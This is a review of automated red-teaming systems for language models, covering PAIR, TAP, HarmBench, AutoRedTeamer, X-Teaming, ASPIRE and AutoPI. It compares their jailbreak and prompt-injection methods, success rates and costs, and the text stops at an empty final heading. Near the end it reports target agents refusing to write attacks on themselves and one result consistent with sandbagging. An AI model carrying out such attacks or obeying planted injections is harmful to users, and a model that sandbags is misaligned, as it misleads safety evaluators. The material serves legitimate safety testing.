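# Automated Red-Teaming Systems for Language Models: Designs, Memory, Attack Success Rates and Costs

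## What an automated red-teaming system does

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Red teams for large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, look for inputs that make the model do what its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger. People did this work by hand at first, and still do some of it. An automated red-teaming system uses other language models for most of the search. These models write the attacks, read the replies and try again.

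A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, often placed in material the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces a model that writes attacks, gives the example of an email or web page in which a third party has planted an instruction to upload sensitive data to an outside server. Prompt injection is more dangerous for agents, which use tools and act on someone's behalf. In a post on its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI ranked prompt injection among the most significant risks it defends against.

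Red teaming is broader than jailbreaking. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther et al., 2026) uses "red teaming" for any search for vulnerabilities that aims to make a model safer, and "jailbreaking" only for bypassing a model's safeguards to obtain harmful answers. Its experiments cover only jailbreaks.

### Why developers automated the work

Human red teams can produce many attacks, such as the 38,961 published with Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But human testers are expensive, and they find only what they think to look for. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but missed one, which hostile users soon exploited to make it send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

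"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, to flag offensive answers. Half a million questions, none written by a person, drew 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the model kept repeating one line of questioning that worked. A high success rate can therefore rest on very few distinct weaknesses, which remains a problem for the field.

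The experiment also gave a reason to keep human testers, who provoked the chatbot more often than the model did. In an earlier dataset, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the first batch of machine-written questions. Most of the model's questions were ordinary ones that happened to draw bad replies.

Perez and colleagues could rely on a classifier because they knew in advance what harm they were looking for. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) did not assume this knowledge in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They sampled the target model's outputs, built a measure of harm from those samples, and then trained a model to write prompts that elicit outputs harmful by that measure.

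Developers today give much the same reasons, plus the need for training data. OpenAI says that human exercises are slow to design and run, and that they cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. It used GPT‑Red's attacks in training GPT‑5.6. Automated testing has also found problems worth fixing. OpenAI updated its Atlas agent after its internal system discovered a new class of prompt injections.

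### The parts and the score

The target is the model or agent under test. The attacker is the model that writes or revises inputs meant to make the target misbehave. A judge, which may be a model, a program or a person, decides whether an attempt succeeded. A test case is one harmful goal and the input used to pursue it.

Most of these systems have black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the target and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. An attacker with the target's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can calculate which changes to an input will help, but outsiders don't have the weights of a commercial model. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the black-box setting the most difficult and realistic one. The system it describes combines two agents with a memory of past attacks and a module that analyses risks.

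The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. For N goals, with v₁ to v_N as the judge's verdicts (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the formula is:

ASR = (1/N) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

If five goals receive the verdicts 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the sum is 3 and the ASR is 3/5, or 60%. A verdict of 1 can mean one success in a single attempt or in ninety, and the judge can be wrong.

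### The loop

Most systems that use language models as attackers run the same cycle. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes it compactly. Let q be the goal and x_k the attack at round k.

1. The system runs x_k against the target and records what happens: the reply and, for an agent, its tool calls and the resulting state of its environment.
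2. The judge compares this record with q and returns 1 or 0. A 1 ends the search.
3. After a 0, a critic works out what blocked the attempt. The target may have recognised the request as harmful, or it may have read a planted instruction and treated it as mere text.
4. A proposer turns x_k and the criticism into a new attack, x_{k+1}, and the cycle starts again until the budget runs out.

Many systems use a single model for steps 3 and 4. Kang and colleagues separate the steps because finding the fault and exploiting it are different tasks. Their judge inspects the simulated environment after the agent has acted, so an attack counts as successful only if the malicious action took place. Jailbreak research commonly uses text classifiers instead.

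### PAIR: one line of revision

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, made this loop standard for jailbreaks. The attacker receives a goal, instructions and some examples. The instructions steer it towards one of three kinds of persuasion: role-playing, logical appeal or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the prompt and answer together. If the attempt fails, the prompt, answer and score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker must comment on what to improve before it writes the next version. The target receives each prompt with no memory of the earlier ones.

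PAIR runs N of these conversations in parallel, each revising a single prompt for at most K rounds, so it sends the target at most N × K prompts per goal. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 conversations of 3 rounds, or at most 90 prompts. They had tried longer conversations and found that success came mostly in the first or second round. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker kept repeating itself. This suggests that PAIR owed much of its success to starting 30 separate conversations rather than to learning from failure.

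Against Vicuna, an open model of the time, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals, with an average of 10 queries, 34 seconds and about three cents per success. GCG, the leading method that used the target's weights, needed about 256,000 queries per goal. PAIR's success rate was 48% against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, but only 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. Mixtral, an open model, did better as the attacker than GPT-3.5 (88% compared with 69%), and Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered.

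### TAP: a branching search

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several variations of a prompt at once instead of revising one prompt repeatedly. In the version that Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tested in *Tree of Attacks*, the attacker writes four variations of each prompt it has kept. An evaluator model removes those that have drifted from the goal before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, counting only a 10 as a jailbreak. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process, for at most ten rounds. With one variation per round and no pruning, TAP is equivalent to PAIR.

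Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 goals with an average of 28.8 queries to the target, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
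| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without pruning of off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching evidently contributes most to the success rate. The version without branching got forty fresh starts per goal and used more queries than full TAP, so a lack of attempts does not explain its low success rate. Pruning mainly reduces the number of queries to the target, but it also raises the success rate, because without it off-topic prompts can fill the ten places and push out useful ones.

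These results are for models that their makers have long since replaced. When Zhou and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP in 2025, both had a 60% attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B, but against Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rates were 4% for PAIR and 5% for TAP. Later systems still use both methods as baselines and components. The AutoRedTeamer paper compares its system with both and also includes PAIR in the system's attack library, the set of methods it can choose from. AgenticRed's comparisons include both as well. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the PAIR paper, calls PAIR a general template for red teaming into which other attacks can fit.

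### HarmBench: a common set of goals

PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 is 48% in the paper that introduced it and 60% in the TAP paper. The two teams used different goals, different versions of GPT-4 and different judges. Such differences were normal at the time. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work and showed that changing the length of the target's answer could move a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench was their attempt at a common standard. It fixes the answer length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and most comparisons between automated systems now draw on it.

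The benchmark has 510 goals, which it calls behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 with an image. They fall into seven subject areas:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation
- harassment
- other illegal activities
- general harm

To choose HarmBench's goals, the team condensed the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They dropped requests that many people might make for good reasons, and they looked for goals on which a model would help more than a search engine. In a small check, one author spent ten minutes searching the web for answers to 20 goals from each of several datasets. The author easily found answers to half of the goals from AdvBench, an older dataset, but to none of HarmBench's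 contextual goals.

A target model fails a HarmBench test if it carries out the request or clearly tries to. Code for a malicious program counts as a failure even if it has bugs. The rule tests willingness rather than competence, so a weak model does not look safe merely because it is bad at the task. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the answer would have helped a criminal.

For all goals except copyright, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. They had both models label thousands of answers, retrained the Llama model on the cases where the two disagreed, and did this fifteen times. The trained judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, but Wan and colleagues later found that on another set of answers it missed 21 of the 48 successes a human annotator had marked. For copyright goals, a program checks whether the output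 overlaps with the protected text, and only actual reproduction counts as a success.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to stop attackers from tuning their methods to the test. They set aside 100 goals for development and 410 for the final evaluation. They also supplied a second, separately trained judge for use during the search, because PAIR and TAP had each used a single judge both to guide the attack and to score it. Some researchers who report HarmBench results use only part of this setup. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 of the goals and had GPT-4o judge the answers with a HarmBench prompt.

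In HarmBench's first large run, each of the 18 attack methods did badly against at least one of the 33 models, and each model was weak against at least one method. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as measuring a model's ability to "robustly refuse harmful requests under adversarial pressure". Benchmarks of this kind test for jailbreaks and provide little information about whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in somebody's email.

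### What later systems add

PAIR needs a person to supply the goals, starts from scratch on each one and is limited to the tactics in its instructions. Later designs address these limits. AutoRedTeamer can start from a broad risk, looks up which attacks worked before and adds new ones from research papers. In AgenticRed, a language model writes whole attacking programs, and the system keeps the best of each generation. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red to attack by rewarding it for succeeding against models that were being trained to resist at the same time.

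A table in the AutoRedTeamer paper compares six systems on five features, and only AutoRedTeamer has all five. Zhou and colleagues made the table themselves, so it is best read as part of their case for the system. It marks ALI-Agent as lacking attack memory, although they write in the text that ALI-Agent and a similar system, RedAgent, have a memory of successful test cases. It marks AutoDAN-Turbo as able to find new attacks. If any stored record of earlier attempts counts as memory, the parts are distributed across the systems as follows.

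| Part | What it adds to the loop | Systems that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Turns a broad risk into concrete test cases | AutoRedTeamer |
| Planning | Picks the attacks to use on each test case | AutoRedTeamer |
| Separate roles | Splits the work between different agents or sessions | AutoRedTeamer; the system of Kang and colleagues |
| Memory | Keeps earlier attempts and outcomes to guide later choices | AutoRedTeamer; AgenticRed; RedAgent and ALI-Agent (successful cases only) |
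| New attacks | Adds methods that the system did not start with | AutoRedTeamer; AgenticRed; AutoDAN-Turbo |
| Training | Adjusts the attacker's own weights | GPT‑Red; the early attackers of Perez and colleagues and Casper and colleagues |

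## Risk analysis and planning: from a risk to a set of tests

PAIR and TAP start from a goal that a person has already written. A company worried about hate speech has only the name of a risk, which someone must turn into requests that a model can answer or refuse. AutoRedTeamer uses three modules for this step. Each is a language model with its own instructions, and the published experiments used Mixtral 8x22B for all three.

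### From "hate speech" to test cases

The Risk Analyzer accepts either a specific request or the name of a risk. In Zhou and colleagues' example, "hate speech", the module splits the category into components, including the targeting of demographic groups, coded language and discriminatory narratives. It then looks for settings where each could appear, such as social media, news commentary, academic writing or a workplace. The module produces a test scope, which pairs every component with concrete scenarios and the harmful outcome to expect if the target fails.

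The Seed Prompt Generator turns the scope into test cases. A seed can be as plain as a request for a racist tweet. The generator varies the group under attack, the setting and the circumstances so that the seeds do not all repeat the same request. Other modules then disguise the seeds with methods from the attack library and send them to the target.

The Relevance Checker assesses whether the disguised versions still test what the user asked about. If a case is off topic, the generator writes a new one. If a case is relevant but vague, the checker marks it for refinement. The example of a vague case in its instructions is a request for a prejudiced statement with a blank where the race should be.

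| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Analyzer | The name of a risk, or a specific request | A test scope: components, scenarios and expected harmful outcomes |
| Seed Prompt Generator | The scope, the number of cases wanted and some sample cases to show the format | Test cases, each with an identifier, a description, an expected outcome and the exact text for the target |
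| Relevance Checker | The user's original input, the scope, the current cases and the target's answers | For each case, the part of the scope it covers and whether it needs replacement or refinement |

Mistakes in the risk analysis are hard to catch later. If the Risk Analyzer omits a form of hate speech, for example, the generator will write no cases for it, and the Relevance Checker is unlikely to detect the gap because it only judges existing cases. Using one model for all three roles makes this worse, since the model may miss the same things as a checker that it missed as an analyzer. Zhou and colleagues also instruct the analyzer to concentrate on the "most harmful or controversial aspects" of a risk, which probably leaves its milder and more common forms with fewer tests.

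The order of the steps also allows off-topic cases to count as successes. In the pseudocode that Zhou and colleagues published, an evaluator first decides whether the target's answer is unsafe. If it is, the case joins the list of successes. The Relevance Checker runs only after that. A case that has drifted off the subject is replaced for the next round but stays on the list. The evaluator also works from the test scope, so it should reject some of these cases itself.

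When a case keeps failing, the generator replaces it with one modelled on cases that have succeeded. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it fills the set with the kinds of request the target handles badly. The success rate on the final set therefore overstates how often the target would have failed on the original set.

### The test on 314 risk categories

Zhou and colleagues tried the whole procedure on AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks compiled from 16 company policies and 8 government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China. Its four levels contain 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from broadest to most specific. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, found that HarmBench covered 12 of the 45 third-level categories. Automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, was missing from HarmBench and two other leading benchmarks, although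 it appears in regulations from all three jurisdictions.

AIR-Bench, the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built on the taxonomy, has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of the 314 categories. The AutoRedTeamer experiment used it as the human standard. Language models drafted the prompts and people edited them, typically two or three times, so "human-curated" describes the benchmark better than "human-written". GPT-4o then reworded the prompts in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, and people checked the results. Four researchers, including AutoRedTeamer's lead author, worked on both projects.

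A GPT-4o judge with separate instructions for each category scores each answer 0 if it gives harmful help, 0.5 if it is ambiguous and 1 if it is a refusal. The judge's agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An attack success rate based on these scores depends on how the ambiguous answers are counted.

AutoRedTeamer received only the names of the 314 categories. It generated test cases, refined them against each target and had the AIR-Bench judge score the answers. Zhou and colleagues switched off attacks that encode a request, so that the final cases would remain readable and others could reuse them. The success rate against Llama-3-Instruct-8B was 0.21 for AIR-Bench's prompts and 0.90 for AutoRedTeamer's. AutoRedTeamer also had higher success rates across the 43 third-level categories that the paper plots.

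Risk analysis cannot be credited with all of that gain. AIR-Bench's prompts go to the target as written, whereas AutoRedTeamer's cases went through up to 20 rounds of attack, feedback and replacement, and the success rate rose over those rounds. To isolate the effect of risk analysis, Zhou and colleagues would have had to refine AIR-Bench's prompts in the same way and then compare the results. Their ablations (runs with one part removed) take out the attack memory, the reasoned choice of attacks and parts of the attack library, but never the Risk Analyzer. On HarmBench they left out the Seed Prompt Generator and refined the benchmark's own goals, so the success rates there are not evidence for the effect of risk analysis either.

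Zhou and colleagues also claim in their abstract that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated benchmarks. To compare diversity, they plotted the embeddings of successful test cases from three randomly chosen third-level categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. AutoRedTeamer's cases spread more widely than those PAIR produced from the same seeds, and they lay closer to AIR-Bench's. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the plot covers only three categories, omits failed cases and includes no numerical measure of diversity.

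### Planning a conversation: X-Teaming

AutoRedTeamer picks its attacks one at a time, whereas *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) has a model plan a whole conversation before sending the first message. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a harmful request is harder to recognise when it is spread over several turns.

For each goal, a planner (GPT-4o) writes 50 plans in five batches of ten, using the earlier batches to avoid repetition. Each plan has a persona such as a journalist, a context that explains the persona's interest, a general approach, and a sequence of turns that leads from a neutral topic to the goal. A second model plays the persona. A verifier, also GPT-4o, scores each answer as it arrives, from 1 for refusal to 5 for full compliance.

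If the score holds or rises, the conversation moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, a Prompt Optimizer rewrites the last message, up to four times. If the plan runs out before any answer scores 5, the planner reads the conversation and adds further steps while keeping the persona and context. The standard limit is seven turns, and the standard configuration tries ten plans per goal.

On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. The best earlier multi-turn method, ActorAttack, reached 84.5% and 68.6%. Against Llama 3 70B, the two methods were level. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X-Teaming needed its largest configuration, with 50 plans and ten turns, to reach 67.9%, barely above ActorAttack's 66.5%. The same configuration reached 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o guided the attacks and scored them, though HarmBench's classifier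 agreed with 84.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

Newer models are still vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. *AMT-X* (2026), which divides these attacks into phases, reports overall success rates of 97.6% to 100% against six models. Each run had only 42 attacks, and the rates fell by 19 to 33 percentage points under a stricter standard that required complete, real and usable detail.

It is harder to tell how much of X-Teaming's success comes from planning. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of plans against a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training against multi-turn attacks. With message rewriting switched off, ten plans gave a success rate of 70.7% and forty gave 97.6%, while fifty gave no further gain. But forty plans also mean up to four times as many conversations, and extra attempts raise a success rate even when the plans are poor. Rahman and colleagues did not run a fair test, which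 would allow the same number of conversations without plans. In another run, a single round of rewriting raised the ten-plan rate from 70.7% to 92.7%, nearly as high as the rate for forty plans without rewriting. These percentages are all consistent with a set of 41 goals, where each goal would be worth 2.4 points, so small differences mean little.

### Planning from a map of the agent: ASPIRE

Attacks on agents need a different kind of plan, because a planted instruction causes harm only if the agent reads it, treats it as something to act on and has a tool that can do the damage. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first identifies routes that meet these conditions, then writes the injections.

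ASPIRE first reads the specifications of the agent's tools and surroundings, so it suits the agent's builders more than outsiders. It identifies where untrusted text can enter (a mailbox, a calendar), which tools fetch that text, and which tools can send, pay, delete or store something. From these it draws a graph of possible routes. It records the evidence so far for each link, so it can distinguish untested links from those that tests have supported or found blocked. In an example from He and colleagues, the agent read an instruction planted in a calendar in four of four tests and went on to send an email in two of them. A confirmation step blocked one route, and the route into the agent's long-term memory remained untested.

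Two models use the graph to choose the next tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences and entry points that nobody has confirmed yet, and the Exploit expert repairs near misses and extends what has worked. Both propose tests in outline:

z = (C, M, E)

C is the consequence the attacker wants, M is the injection method and E is where the injection is placed. A third model completes the outline by writing an ordinary user request, T, and the injected text, P, giving the full test (C, M, E, T, P). Rules then check whether the consequence occurred, and a language model works out where a failed attempt stalled. The system updates the graph after each test. A run lasts eight rounds, and each expert makes up to eight proposals per round.

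ASPIRE also has a strategy memory, separate from the graph of what tests have shown about the current target. This memory holds advice from earlier runs on how to search, such as moving to a different entry point after repeated refusals. Each entry records the type of decision, whether the lesson is an encouragement or a warning, when it applies, what happened and what to do. The lessons are drawn from decisions that advanced, redirected or stalled a search, and the system can weaken or ignore them when they conflict with evidence from the current target. AutoRedTeamer's attack memory, by contrast, records how particular attacks performed.

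He et al. tested ASPIRE in the simulated environments of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which cover tasks in areas such as banking, travel and GitHub. The table gives the share of tests run that succeeded. Gemini 3.7 Flash was both the attacker and the model behind the target agent.

| Version | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Full ASPIRE | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Without strategy memory | 45.0% | 32.2% |
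| One general model in place of the two experts | 34.7% | 25.2% |
| Without the graph | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three rival attackers scored at most 0.7% in the main experiments. One of them, VeriGrey, had averaged 67.8% on AgentDojo against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash by a closely related measure, so newer targets resist such attacks far better. But the comparison favored ASPIRE, which chose its own consequences and wrote the user's request, while the rivals had to work with fixed user tasks. He and colleagues give the example of a request to review the schedule and handle any follow-ups, which prompts the agent to act on whatever it finds in the calendar.

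The ablation of the graph is the most direct evidence here that planning matters, though it is strange that the result fell to exactly zero in all seven domains. Without the graph, the experts may have lacked basic information about which tools and entry points belong together, and a plain list might have recovered some of the loss. The ablation shows that ASPIRE depends on its map of tools and entry points, but not that the map has to be an evolving graph. The gain from strategy memory is smaller but steadier, averaging about seven points across four attacker models.

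### Coverage of harms, wordings and techniques

A coverage figure means little unless it states what is covered. He and colleagues report near-complete coverage, with 98.4% of tools and all 27 injection environments, but the figure for tools counts those that read information. ASPIRE's successful attacks reached only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, which are the ones that cause the harm, and only 10 of 24 in the GitHub environment.

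AutoRedTeamer's 314 categories measure coverage of harms, but such a taxonomy can include only risks that somebody has already named. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks. An average over categories also doesn't account for how often each harm comes up. In the chat logs that Yu and colleagues use, requests for sexual content are more than 100 times as common as requests about self-harm.

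Embedding distances are closer to a measure of variety in wording and subject. On such a measure, X-Teaming's plans scored 0.702 for diversity and ActorAttack's scored 0.278. The messages the attackers sent scored 0.466 and 0.288, so much of the variety in X-Teaming's plans did not appear in its conversations. Rewriting a single role-play in ten dialects can also increase the distance between texts without adding a new way past the target's safeguards.

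Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, therefore count techniques. They start from a published taxonomy of prompt injections, with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and define technique coverage as the fraction of these that produced at least one success. Their argument for doing so is simple. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacks of class c. An attacker will pick the class that works, so the target is only as robust as its lowest R_c. If testers try only the classes in some set S, then

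lowest R_c within S ≥ lowest R_c over all classes

and the test flatters the target unless S happens to include its weakest point. They cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker kept to a single technique. The general attacker had evidently not got the most out of that technique.

Damianakis and Psounis's own system, AutoPI, writes an injection for every sub-technique and revises the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found a working injection for more than 90% of the techniques, and none of the other attackers passed 65%. AutoPI had the advantage of searching with the same taxonomy that they used to score it. They also found that starting from one strong, known injection took fewer attempts to succeed but worked with fewer techniques.

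ASPIRE's results show that a higher success rate can come with lower coverage. The Exploit expert alone had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment, while the Explore expert alone had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Which defence looks best can also depend on the measure. Of the three defences that He and colleagues tried, PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, but MELON removed more of the distinct combinations (18.8%, against 12.5% for PI-Guard). All six injection methods still worked against each defence.

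## How the work is divided between agents

ASPIRE's Explore and Exploit experts both propose the next test and differ only in what they look for. Other systems give their agents different jobs, and "dual-agent" can mean at least three arrangements. Zhou and colleagues call AutoRedTeamer a dual-agent framework because one agent finds new attacks in research papers while the other runs tests. Kang and colleagues split a single search between a critic and a proposer. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

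| Division | What passes between the two | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finding attacks / running tests | Working attack code | Whenever a new attack is ready |
| Criticising / proposing | A diagnosis of the last failure | After each failed attempt |
| Attacking / defending | Attacks that the defender learns to resist | In each round of training |

In the last row, a low success rate is the goal, because the system is meant to produce a safer model. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained began with a 73% success rate against a model with added jailbreak defences, and the defender eventually cut the rate to 7%. In the other two arrangements, both agents help attack the target, so a low rate means either that the target is robust or that the search was poor.

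### AutoRedTeamer: one agent researches, the other tests

AutoRedTeamer's strategy proposer agent starts with a small attack library and the papers its attacks came from. It selects recent papers on jailbreaking, drafts attacks based on them and writes each one as Python code that alters a test case. It then tests each attack on some HarmBench goals and revises any that succeed on fewer than 30%. Attacks that pass go into the library, each with a first estimate of its success rate.

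The red teaming agent, which includes the modules for risk analysis and test cases, takes its attacks from that library. All the attacks have the same software interface, so the agent can use a new one without information about how the proposer made it. The agent records the result of each use in the attack memory.

The red teaming agent passes very little information back to the proposer. The proposer scores papers on novelty, on how much the method differs from those already in the library, and on the success rates they report. These criteria don't include which kinds of test case the red teaming agent keeps failing on. If a target resists every attack in the library when the subject is fraud, the criteria don't lead the proposer to look for an attack better suited to fraud.

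Zhou and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the attack code and Mixtral 8x22B for every other module. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most resistant of the four targets. The attack library it helped write succeeded against it on 28% of goals.

Since only the library connects the two agents, neither has to wait for the other. The paper's text describes building the library first and then testing, while its main diagram shows the two running in parallel, and the design allows both. A developer may want to test every new version of a model, whereas useful new attacks appear only as researchers publish them.

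The costs also fall at different times. For Llama 3.1 70B, Zhou and colleagues report 82 model calls to extend the library, paid once, and 14 calls for each test case. With N test cases, the average is

14 + 82/N calls per test case.

That comes to 14.3 for the 240 HarmBench goals in the experiment and 22.2 for a run of ten, where fewer tests share the proposer's work.

The library began with four attacks written by people, and the proposer added eight. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 82% with the full library and 75% with the human-written attacks alone. This seven-point gain measures the value of a larger library. It doesn't show that two agents do better than one, because adding the same eight attacks by hand would presumably have produced the same gain.

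### Who should criticise and who should propose

Kang and colleagues ran the most careful test of a division of labour in red teaming, varying which session did each job. A session is one running conversation with a model, including everything the model has read and done in it. After a failed attack, the target's session still contains the instructions it was following, its tool results and, in some frameworks, its reasoning. A separate critic has only what the testing software passes on. In each comparison, the target, critic and proposer were the same underlying model, so one role could not do better simply because a more capable model filled it.

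The baseline came from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for attacking agents in simulated workplaces. In the baseline, a separate judge analyses each failure and advises a separate attacker. In the arrangement that Kang and colleagues recommend, the target session writes the diagnosis instead. Only that diagnosis goes to the attacker, which writes the next attack using the diagnosis and a record of earlier attempts. The software then resets the environment and runs the new attack from the same starting point. In the remaining arrangement, the target session writes both the diagnosis and the next attack.

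The tests covered telecoms, office workflows, customer relations and coding. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's agent framework and GPT-5.1 in two others, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw. The attacks were either prompt injections or "direct misuse", in which the user gives the agent a harmful instruction. The table shows the attack success rates, and its last four rows are from a smaller follow-up on GPT-5.5.

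| Test | Separate critic, separate proposer | Target as critic, separate proposer | Target in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57.3% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| Direct misuse | 73.1% | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| Prompt injection | 49.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK, direct misuse | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK, prompt injection | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw, direct misuse | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
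| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw, prompt injection | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

Letting the target session criticise attacks raised the overall attack success rate by 5.9 points. Letting it write the next attack as well then lowered the rate by 17.0 points. Criticism by the target helped more with prompt injection than with direct misuse. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that an injection can fail because the agent never opened a document or a tool returned an error, which an outsider may not see in the final reply.

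Self-criticism raised success rates for all three agents and both kinds of attack, but the size of the gain is less certain. For direct misuse, the three agents gained 1.0, 9.8 and 5.7 points, and no single weighting of their results yields the overall rates of 73.1% and 76.0%. The largest gain in any domain was from 44.4% to 66.7%, for direct attacks on office workflows, which is consistent with a rise from four to six successes out of nine. The detailed results printed for that domain can't be used to check this because they are identical to those for telecoms.

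#### Why the target diagnoses well

To test which part of the target session's context mattered, Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning and left the rest of the interaction in place. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, the success rate of subsequent attacks fell from 31% to 17% for prompt injection and from 42% to 25% for direct misuse. With GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, it fell from 82% to 67% for prompt injection and from 71% to 65% for direct misuse. These rates don't match the main results for the same GPT-5.1 agent (66.1% for prompt injection and 85.5% for direct misuse), so this test probably used a different set of tasks.

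The result suggests that the target is a good critic because of the information it has. A separate critic given the complete record, including the reasoning, might do as well, since the same model reading the same text should reach a similar diagnosis. Kang and colleagues did not test this. They don't specify what the separate critic received, though they list that among the details a full report should include. The 5.9-point gap could therefore shrink if a developer gave the critic a more complete log.

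A general argument from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, helps to make sense of this. Let C be everything in one agent's context, M a message written from C for another agent, and Y the correct answer, here the real cause of the failure. Since M is produced from C alone,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, or how much X reveals about Y. A summary cannot reveal more about the cause than the record it summarises. Handing over a diagnosis always risks losing something, and nothing is lost if the session that holds the record makes the diagnosis itself.

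#### Why it proposes badly

The target session was a much worse proposer than a separate attacker, although by the same reasoning it should have been better, since it holds its own diagnosis and the information behind it. When the target session had to write the next attack, it refused on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker wrote it. Counted by individual steps, refusals rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. The inequality describes what an ideal reader could get out of C, and a model that refuses to use the information it has is not an ideal reader.

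The pattern varied between agents. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw went from refusing almost no tasks to refusing 84.0% of them. Gemini refused 71% to 80% of tasks in every arrangement, so proposing had little effect on its refusals. GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK refused only 3.6% of tasks as its own proposer, but its success rate fell from 85.5% to 60.6% for direct misuse and from 66.1% to 44.1% for prompt injection.

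Kang and colleagues describe that last case as consistent with sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability without openly refusing, but they do not claim to know of a motive. Another possible explanation is that the target had less information when making its proposals, because it starts each attempt afresh while the separate attacker keeps a history of earlier attempts.

How safe a model looks depends partly on which model proposes the attacks. A developer who asks a model to attack itself may mistake its reluctance to write attacks for resistance to them.

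#### The check on GPT-5.5

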